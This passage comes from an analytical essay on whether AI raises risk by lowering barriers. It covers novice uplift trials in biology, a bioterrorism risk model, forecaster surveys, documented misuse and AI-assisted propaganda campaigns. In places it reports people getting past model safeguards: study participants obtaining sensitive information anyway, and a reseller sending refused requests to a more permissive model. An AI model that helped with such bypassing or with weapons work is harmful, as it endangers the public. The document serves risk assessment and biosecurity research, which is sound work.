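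In this example, a study of the first 50 streets would be right about those streets. Tompson and colleagues compared each street with itself over time, so lasting differences between quiet and busy streets do not bias their estimate. But the result may not hold for streets that the council had good reason to leave lit. An expert commenting on the 62-authority study for the Science Media Centre said it was "not a blank cheque for further turn-offs and dimmings."

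Councils that expected no harm may also have been more willing to take part. Uttley, Canwell and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?*, noting that only 62 of 174 authorities supplied data. Their own study suggests that darkness does increase crime. They compared crimes in South Yorkshire at the same hours of the day in seasons when those hours were light and seasons when they were dark, using hours that were always light as a control. In the main analysis, which used evening hours, darkness raised the odds of crime by about 30 per cent. With morning hours, the increase was 13 per cent and less certain. The method only works for hours that are light for part of the year, so it cannot test the middle of the night, when councils switched their lights off.

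In a randomised trial in New York, researchers put very bright temporary lights in 40 high-crime public housing developments. Serious outdoor crime at night fell by about a third compared with 40 others, with little sign of displacement. The lights were far brighter than ordinary street lamps, so the size of the effect does not carry over to an English suburb. But the contrast is what one would expect if most of the crime that lights prevent is in a minority of places.

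The same kind of selection affects any record of past removals, including the American states' decisions to drop vehicle inspections. Officials tend to remove the safeguards they believe do the least. When they judge well, most of the removals on record are harmless, which makes the remaining safeguards look less useful than they are. They can also judge badly, as Auckland's council did. AI lowers incidental barriers such as cost and effort without anyone first checking which ones matter, so a good record from careful councils is weak evidence of what will happen when a technology removes barriers.

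### When people switch

Crime does not always move when one place becomes harder to target. Tompson and colleagues cite reviews in which crime often fell nearby after prevention in one area, perhaps because offenders overestimated how far the measures extended. Substitution is likely when people have a fixed aim, know of an alternative and can switch easily.

All three conditions held for people stealing from cars in the Thames Valley. They wanted something to sell and did not care whose car it came from. They probably knew the next street, and they could walk there in a minute. Dimmed streets were more clustered than darkened ones, so a brighter street was often further away. Tompson and colleagues found no shift in thefts from dimmed streets to neighbouring ones, though thefts may have shifted to other times of day.

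A person in a suicidal crisis often has no fixed aim, which is probably why barriers save lives even where alternatives exist. Merli and Costanza report that some people who survived attempts at a San Francisco bridge said they would not have considered another place or method.

These conditions also help predict what happens when a route becomes easier. A propagandist who already has writers and editing software may use AI mostly for work he would have done anyway. But if someone equally determined has no workable alternative, and a new tool lets that person succeed for the first time, all the harm is additional. Determination therefore leads to substitution only when the person already had another way to achieve the same aim.

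## Expertise: what experiments with novices show

Dario Amodei's argument about biological weapons depends on AI being able to supply the expertise a novice lacks. Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Two uplift studies using models from around mid-2025 had very different results. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on tasks done at a computer, but hardly anyone in either group finished the work in a laboratory.

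### Four times as accurate at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding tasks, each working either with AI or without it. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

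Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also took four of the tests, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may have come from having more time. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

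The ratio looks less dramatic beside the actual scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts them at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI were still wrong about five times in six. (These scores give a ratio of 3.4, which differs from the published estimate, perhaps because that estimate adjusts for differences between people and tasks.) The scoring was strict, though, and some tests asked for every correct statement in a list of four to ten, which is hard even for someone who knows most of the answer.

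The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The novices must have been ignoring good advice or failing to ask for it. If so, uplift could grow as the public gets better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

As Scale AI, the company that ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, makes clear, none of this involved a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

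Good answers about an experiment do not guarantee that the experiment will succeed. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether this ability would help a beginner do laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people at most, so the non-profit Active Site ran a much larger randomised trial.

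*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 people were randomly assigned to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, they attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they were not allowed to ask anyone for help. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

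The study had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided beforehand that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
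| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The forecasters in the table were 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed them before the results were known, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The forecasters were too optimistic about the novices, especially those with AI.

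AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though chance could just about explain the gap. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

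Partial progress may matter a lot, because someone who is most of the way through a task after eight weeks might finish it in twelve, and a real attacker would have no fixed deadline. But it may matter very little if a later step would stop nearly everyone, no matter how quickly they reached it.

### What the intervals do and do not rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.8 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that if AI had truly raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the difference was small.

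Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Both no effect and a doubling are well within that range, but a tripling is unlikely, and a fourfold gain like the one at the desk is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less trust than a planned one, though other versions of the model gave similar averages.

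The desk study's interval begins at 2.63, almost exactly where this one ends. The studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. But with models of roughly the same generation, novices improved far more at answering questions than at doing the work, so the gain in answering questions is a poor estimate of the gain in doing the work.

Gains on each task could in principle compound. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become 2.7 times as likely. That did not seem to happen here, as the same statistical model estimates that success at all three core tasks was 1.3 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

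These results also give a rough idea of how high the barrier was. About one novice in 15 got past it without AI, so a tool that removed it completely would have made success about 15 times as likely. The models of mid-2025 evidently had no such effect. This calculation applies only to the conditions of the trial, and an attacker's conditions would be harder in some ways and easier in others. The participants had a finished laboratory, a stock of materials and separate, partly simplified tasks, but they had only 156 hours and could not study at home or ask a friend.

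The trial supports the narrow conclusion that, in mid-2025, AI did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect" on the main measure, which seems about right. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

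### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The low success rates have two main explanations. One is that participants knew roughly what to do but lacked the tacit knowledge to do it, meaning know-how that comes with practice and is hard to convey in writing. In that case, better models would change little until they could somehow teach manual skill. The other is that participants got wrong instructions from the models, in which case better models could raise success rates quickly.

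One of Hong and colleagues' findings seems to favour the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it. Two other findings fit either explanation. Between the second and the eighth week, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using the models more also did not predict success at growing cells. People would also lose faith in an adviser who was often wrong, and would get little out of consulting one more often.

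The results for the separate tasks fit the first explanation less well. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. The AI group did no better at completing the DNA assembly task, which begins with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer. The models often got this part wrong. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

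### Recounting the failures

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see where participants had gone wrong. They focused on the start of the DNA assembly task, when participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them. The work was a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND.

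Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a combination of DNA pieces that could not have worked, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, although many of them had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 made the right product, so the other 44 seemed to have started with a good plan and failed in the lab.

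| People in the AI group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 21% | 41% |

The overall success rate is the same in both columns, 12 out of 60, but the recount attributes many more of the failures to wrong plans rather than bench work, so it implies a larger benefit from better advice. On the original count, correcting every wrong plan would have given four more people a correct plan, and perhaps one of them would have succeeded. On the recount, it would have given 31 more people a correct plan. If 41 per cent of them had succeeded too, the total would have risen from 12 to about 25.

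That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may differ from those who did not. They may have known more biology, asked the models better questions or been more careful, and any of these could also have helped them in the lab. If the other 31 would have succeeded only half as often, the total would have been about 18. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how the others would have done with a correct plan, and they present 41 per cent as the highest possible rate.

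The method of counting may also inflate the figure, because the recount classifies people by their last attempt. Someone who started with the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, concluded that the pieces must be wrong and switched to others would count as a planning failure, although the original problem was manual. Nobody who succeeded could have been misclassified this way. It isn't clear how many people, if any, switched for this reason.

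Only 41 per cent of the people with a workable approach succeeded. The reanalysis therefore shows that novices faced two substantial barriers in this task, one purely intellectual and the other a matter of hands-on skill. Even with the models of mid-2025, about half of the people who requested materials did not get past the intellectual barrier. The figures cover one task and only the AI group, so they cannot show whether the internet group planned any better.

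### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions. The second difference may be the more important one for novices, who often leave out details an expert would know to include. The reanalysis concludes that the models in the trial gave less help than a current model could have (quoted by the data scientist Turner in *November 2026 links*, 2026).

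The intellectual barrier in the DNA task has therefore probably fallen a long way since the trial, but how much this would raise completion is uncertain. The recount implies that completion of that task would roughly double at most if the hands-on success rate stayed the same, plus any gain from helping the 17 people who never requested materials. Better advice during the bench work could also raise the hands-on rate. But the desk study showed that novices often get less out of a model than it can offer, so they may not get the full benefit of better advice in the lab.

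Other evidence of progress comes from tests of the models alone. In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tests are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test closer to ordinary laboratory work. In its 100 routine tasks, AI agents have to interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that scientific papers tend to leave out. Recognising a failed experiment is one of the things a novice without a mentor most needs help with. However, the test measures how well an agent interprets data, and a novice also has to produce the data and act on the interpretation.

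No hands-on trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. A new one would be well worth its cost. It should include many more people or run for longer, because low completion rates in the first trial left the main comparison with little statistical power. It should also record every attempt, not only the last, so that researchers can separate bad plans from bad technique. Better still, it could give a correct plan to a randomly chosen group of participants. This would measure the hands-on success rate directly, whereas people who find the right plan on their own may be unusual.

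Trials of this kind are also slow. The trial ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November, by which time the models it covered were far out of date. Such trials will always cover older models, so anyone using them to judge current risk has to add an estimate of what has changed.

### The dispute about tacit knowledge

People who regard tacit knowledge as a strong barrier argue that a written method leaves out much of what is needed to make an experiment work. Much of what an experienced scientist knows is manual skill or the ability to recognize things by sight, such as how cells look shortly before they die. Some of it is shared by a team that has worked out together how to make a difficult method work. People usually learn these things by working beside someone who already knows them. A language model learns mainly from written text,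 so on this view it will be weakest where the novice is weakest. Hong and colleagues make the related point that tests of AI in biology check facts and short problems but not the ability to carry out a long procedure by hand.

The opposing view has been gaining advocates. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argues that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also argue that text can convey the elements of success, and that the models of the time could already supply them. The examples show that people can sometimes teach themselves such work, but they are weak evidence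 of how often people would succeed with biological weapons, because those who try and fail leave few records and making explosives requires different skills.

SecureBio went further in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a procedure in the right order and spotting common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that the harder skills are a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest routes to harm need only the easier ones, so inexperience protects the public much less than people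 suppose.

The number of people who have learned laboratory work is good evidence that the skills are learnable. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biological systems. But most of these people had teachers, working equipment and classmates to ask. The evidence is weaker for somebody working alone and in secret, whose situation would be closer to that of the Active Site participants.

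The trial partly supports each side. SecureBio estimates that people can learn to grow cells in days and become competent within a few weeks. The internet-only group's 55 per cent success rate on that task fits this estimate well, given that nobody taught them. SecureBio makes a similar estimate for producing viruses, but far fewer participants succeeded at that task than the researchers had expected. Some may have run out of time, because they had to finish growing cells first. The trial suggests that individual basic skills are a modest barrier for a motivated beginner, while completing several demanding tasks in a row without help is a much higher one.

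SecureBio's position is more limited than the word "myth" implies. *October 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes the organisation as saying it does not claim that anyone with basic laboratory skills could go on to develop a biological weapon. It objects to treating inexperience as "a categorical barrier". Few defenders of tacit knowledge need to claim that inexperience stops everyone. A barrier that stops 93 per cent of novices is worth having, though it would still let through 70 people if a thousand tried.

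In the same passage, SecureBio claims that laboratory skill was not what held back the novices who tried to make biological weapons in the past. If that is right, AI that only taught laboratory skills would have made little difference to them. The danger would instead come from AI that eased whatever did stop them, which a trial of laboratory tasks cannot measure. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a longer study of the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

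A person without hands-on skill can sometimes have others do the skilled work. Rodriguez and colleagues write that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity should pay more attention to insiders, who already have the skill, and to AI agents that misuse contract research firms or cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. These firms can refuse suspicious orders, so how well they check their customers may matter more as AI gets better at planning experiments.

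## From ability to attack: forecasts of biological risk

Trials with novices measure how many people could do the laboratory work. To estimate deaths, a forecaster also has to judge how many people would want to attack, how many of them would be stopped, and how much damage a successful attack would do. In one detailed model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15 per cent today and would be about 1 per cent if AI taught the necessary skills. Nearly half of that increase depends on an assumption about motive rather than ability.

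### Six quantities multiplied together

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a longer version of the product formula for independent barriers:

expected deaths a year = people × share able to make a dangerous virus × share of those whom nobody stops × share who try × chance that an attack starts an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

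An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. The model covers individuals and very small groups, and leaves out states and larger organisations.

The main AI scenario assumes that a laboratory trial finds AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and that a panel of judges rates the attack plans graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. The novice trial of mid-2025 found no gain on its main measure, but its wide interval does not rule out a gain of about this size.

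Righetti estimates the inputs separately for three groups. Where AI changes an input, an arrow leads from today's value to the new one.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those whom nobody stops | 67% | 26% | 26% |
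| Share who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

The last row is the product of the four above it. (In his own tables, Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but his calculations use it as the share who would not be.) Adding the groups gives a yearly chance of an attack of 0.8 per cent today and 5.7 per cent with AI. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent today and 1.14 per cent with AI. His published figures, 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, differ slightly because they come from simulations in which every input varies.

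### Where the increase comes from

The headline condition concerns science graduates, but the scenario also changes four other inputs. Making the changes one at a time shows how much each adds:

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Today | 0.16% |
| Graduates' ability rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Everyone else's ability rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' ability rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
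| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.14% |

A laboratory trial could measure only the first of these changes, which triples the risk. Righetti explains in a footnote that if people know AI has improved their chances, more of them may be willing to try, which accounts for the last change. That is plausible, but there is no data on how large this effect is, and without it the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold. The effect also depends on the changes that come before it. If the share who try doubled while ability stayed at today's level, the risk would rise only from 0.16 to 0.20 per cent.

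The few novices who could succeed in a laboratory today are probably unusually capable, so they are also better than average at avoiding detection. If AI let ordinary people succeed in the laboratory, the average attacker would be easier to stop. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning, the scenario's other condition, would roughly cancel this out, so the numbers stay the same.

Because the inputs multiply, halving one that applies to everybody halves the result. Halving an input for a single group has a smaller effect, which depends on how much of the risk comes from that group:

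| Input halved | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Any one input for PhDs | 0.10% | 1.02% |
| Any one input for science graduates | 0.15% | 0.79% |
| Any one input for everyone else | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 0.08% | 0.57% |

PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk today, but in the AI scenario science graduates account for 60 per cent of it.

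Halving an input is a mild test for the least certain ones. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the share of PhDs who would try in a given year runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. At the top of that range, today's risk would be about 1.2 per cent, slightly more than the central estimate for the AI scenario. He reached these figures mostly by analogy with other rates, such as publicly listed plots to assassinate American presidents (about 0.08 per million people a year) and past cases of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon (about 0.01 per million).

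The number of deaths per epidemic is also very uncertain. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million, but such averages depend heavily on a small chance of an enormous epidemic. In the sources he compares, most averages fall between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

In the model's best-known result, yearly deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. Righetti calls these expected deaths, but they are medians of the simulations, and an expected value is a mean. A minority of simulations with very high death tolls raises the mean far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and roughly fits the published ranges, both means are about four times the medians, and the increase is closer to 50,000 deaths a year. The higher figure is the right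 one for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the expected harm, though it depends even more on the rare extreme cases.

### What forecasters think

Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower, at 0.1 per cent today and 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario. They had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges for the same input did not overlap.

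In a larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters directly estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

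The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. By these forecasts, the two measures would undo about nine tenths of the increase, but nobody has tested them together.

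These conditional answers are hard to reconcile. It would surely be more alarming if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if an AI scored well on a written test, yet the median forecast was slightly higher for the test. Perhaps experts took the score as a sign that AI would help skilled people too, or the difference may just be noise. Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed a partly different mix of forecasters, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent before the results of the novice trial came out, and it fell to 0.2 per cent afterwards. People seem to raise their forecasts more when asked to imagine a striking result than when one arrives.

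Forecasters in the later survey also expected risk to rise much less than ability. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Similarly, in Righetti's model, multiplying the ability of both non-PhD groups by five, with everything else unchanged, only doubles the risk, because most of today's risk comes from people who are already skilled.

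The agreement between the model and the surveys is less reassuring than it looks. The surveys cover accidents and attacks by any group, including states, whereas Righetti's model covers only deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti also used the survey of 46 experts as one source for his inputs, so his result is not independent of that survey.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

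Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) asks who would be most likely to have caused a biological disaster if one happened. In their model, an actor must complete a series of independent steps. Powerful actors are rarer than weak ones, but the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose one powerful organisation passes each step with a probability of 90 per cent, and 1,000 individuals each pass it with a probability of 10 per cent. If all of them try, the expected number of successes is:

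| Steps | The organisation | The 1,000 individuals together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 10 |

When an attack requires many steps, a successful one almost certainly comes from the organisation, even though individuals outnumber it a thousand to one. Removing a step raises the organisation's chance of success by only a ninth but makes each individual ten times as likely to succeed, so once three steps remain, a successful attack is more likely to come from an individual. The same shift occurs in Righetti's model, where AI moves most of the risk from PhDs to science graduates.

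According to Montague (2023), the 2020 paper argues that weak actors now make up most of the danger. In the model, this is true only when the chain is short. Montague notes that Sandberg and Nelson also accepted that a single step much harder than the others might overturn the conclusion. Suppose the 1,000 individuals also faced a step that only one in 10,000 could pass. Even if AI removed every other step, the expected number of successes would be 0.1.

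### Why biological attacks are rare

In their question, Sandberg and Nelson assume that somebody attempts a biological attack, but very few people have. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The biosecurity practitioners she interviewed told her that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or choose when it spreads, and it may kill the people he is fighting for. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so she thinks it does not yet give attackers much reason to switch to biology.

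This is a good argument about most terrorists, who want publicity, revenge or political change and can pursue these by other means. It is weaker for the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible, because an epidemic can kill far more people than an ordinary bomb. Righetti mentions doomsday cults and people who believe that humanity should die out. He adds that loners may be more willing than organised groups to kill indiscriminately, since they have fewer allies they would want to protect. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a motive for mass killing. It tried and failed to make biological weapons, and the difficulty seems to have been part of the reason it turned to the nerve gas sarin.

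The blog post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view to Olvera's. It argues that attacks are rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

The historical record cannot easily settle this, because attacks would be rare whether people lacked the ability or the motive. How much we can infer about motive depends on how many people could have attacked and didn't. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could attack today. If that many had been able to for ten years and none had done so, the share who try each year would very probably be below about 3 per million. But two experts whom Olvera consulted gave estimates of the number of able Americans that ranged from tens of thousands down to fewer than a hundred. If only 300 people worldwide had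 been able to attack, ten years without an attack would be consistent with a yearly share as high as one in a thousand.

Each of the two reassuring explanations therefore weakens the evidence for the other. The harder biological weapons are to make, the less we can infer from the scarcity of past attacks about what people would do if making these weapons became easy. Some indirect evidence comes from people who can already kill on a large scale. Airline pilots could crash their planes at any time, and hardly any do. Righetti uses pilot suicides as one comparison and guesses that attempts to start an epidemic are more than ten times rarer. I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, but the comparison makes it unlikely that more than a tiny minority would attack if they could.

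A tiny minority willing to attack can still matter if enough people are able to. If one able person in ten million tries each year, 89,000 able people would make about one attempt a century. The 981,000 in Righetti's AI scenario would make about one a decade, and 20 million would make two a year.

That calculation assumes that motive and ability are unrelated. If most people who want to attack are unskilled, AI would help the people the skill barrier now stops, and the risk multiplier would be larger. If trained biologists are more likely to think of such an attack, as Righetti assumes, more of the risk already exists and AI adds proportionally less.

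### Recorded misuse

AI companies can see some of what people attempt with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It treats the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls, but "not of the imminence of biological threats". A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

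The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is easy to misread. According to the article, Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that users do not openly say they want to build such a weapon.

In two of the cases, users took another route when a safeguard blocked them. One platform that resold access to Claude used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse, so the safeguard may only have changed who supplied the help. In the other case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models. That safeguard reduced the help the researcher got, which Anthropic estimated was mostly clerical.

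None of the five cases involves a novice planning an attack alone, but this is weak evidence that such people do not exist. If Righetti's rates also apply to people who would fail, only two or three people in the world make a serious attempt each year, and they may use another company's model or none. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and did not publish a full count.

The evidence of help with conventional weapons is stronger. Anthropic describes six cases (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen). In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. A test firing apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. AI eased a shortage of skilled staff here, but the group already had a weapons programme,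 the hardware and a reason to use it.

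## Cost: cheaper propaganda and cheaper hacking

AI has made both propaganda and hacking cheaper, but it has probably added more to the danger from hacking. Propagandists already had more material than people wanted to read, but they lacked an audience. Many hackers lacked skill or time, and AI now supplies some of both. Fraud relies on persuasion, as propaganda does, but it is closer to hacking here because much of a scammer's expense was the labour of talking to each victim.

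### The argument that demand is the limit

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier called overblown the widespread fear that chatbots and image generators would mislead voters with a flood of false content. They argued that false content was already plentiful and cheap to produce, yet most people saw very little of it. A small minority consumed most of it, and they sought it out because it suited their views, not because they had nothing better to read, so any additional false content would mostly go unread.

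They made similar arguments about quality and targeting. Photo-editing software had made convincing fakes possible for decades, but people who wanted to mislead often used simpler methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph, because those worked well enough. Tailoring a message to each reader also requires data about the reader and a way to reach them, and a text generator provides neither.

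Propagandists also compete for attention. If ten groups each publish ten times as much, their readers have no more time to read. A group can gain readers only by drawing them away from something else, and publishing more is a poor way to do that.

The 2024 elections were an early test. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that WIRED journalists had compiled. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the rest, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and found it modest. A cost that small may stop a prankster, but it won't stop a government or a well-funded campaign. However, the list included only cases that journalists had noticed, so it would miss undetected fakes.

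Both works describe tools that are now old. But the argument about demand depends little on how good the tools are, so if it is right, later campaigns with better tools would still struggle to find readers.

### Propaganda campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Most of the campaigns that OpenAI has exposed since then fit that prediction. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Despite this elaborate setup, the campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Some operators have tried to automate distribution as well as writing, which produces more posts but not necessarily more readers. Accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate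 logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

Two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 did better. They were the first the company had reported as high-impact (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The table includes a weaker campaign from OpenAI's earlier reports for comparison.

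| Activity | Route to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that ChatGPT user data had leaked | Posts on one platform | 1 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
| Iranian articles | Online publications, under fake bylines | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | A front research centre and stories in the press | 5 |

The Russian operators ran an organization called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that it employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees wrote much of what the center published, in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they mainly used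 it to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those reports are not reliable evidence of the campaign's success, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

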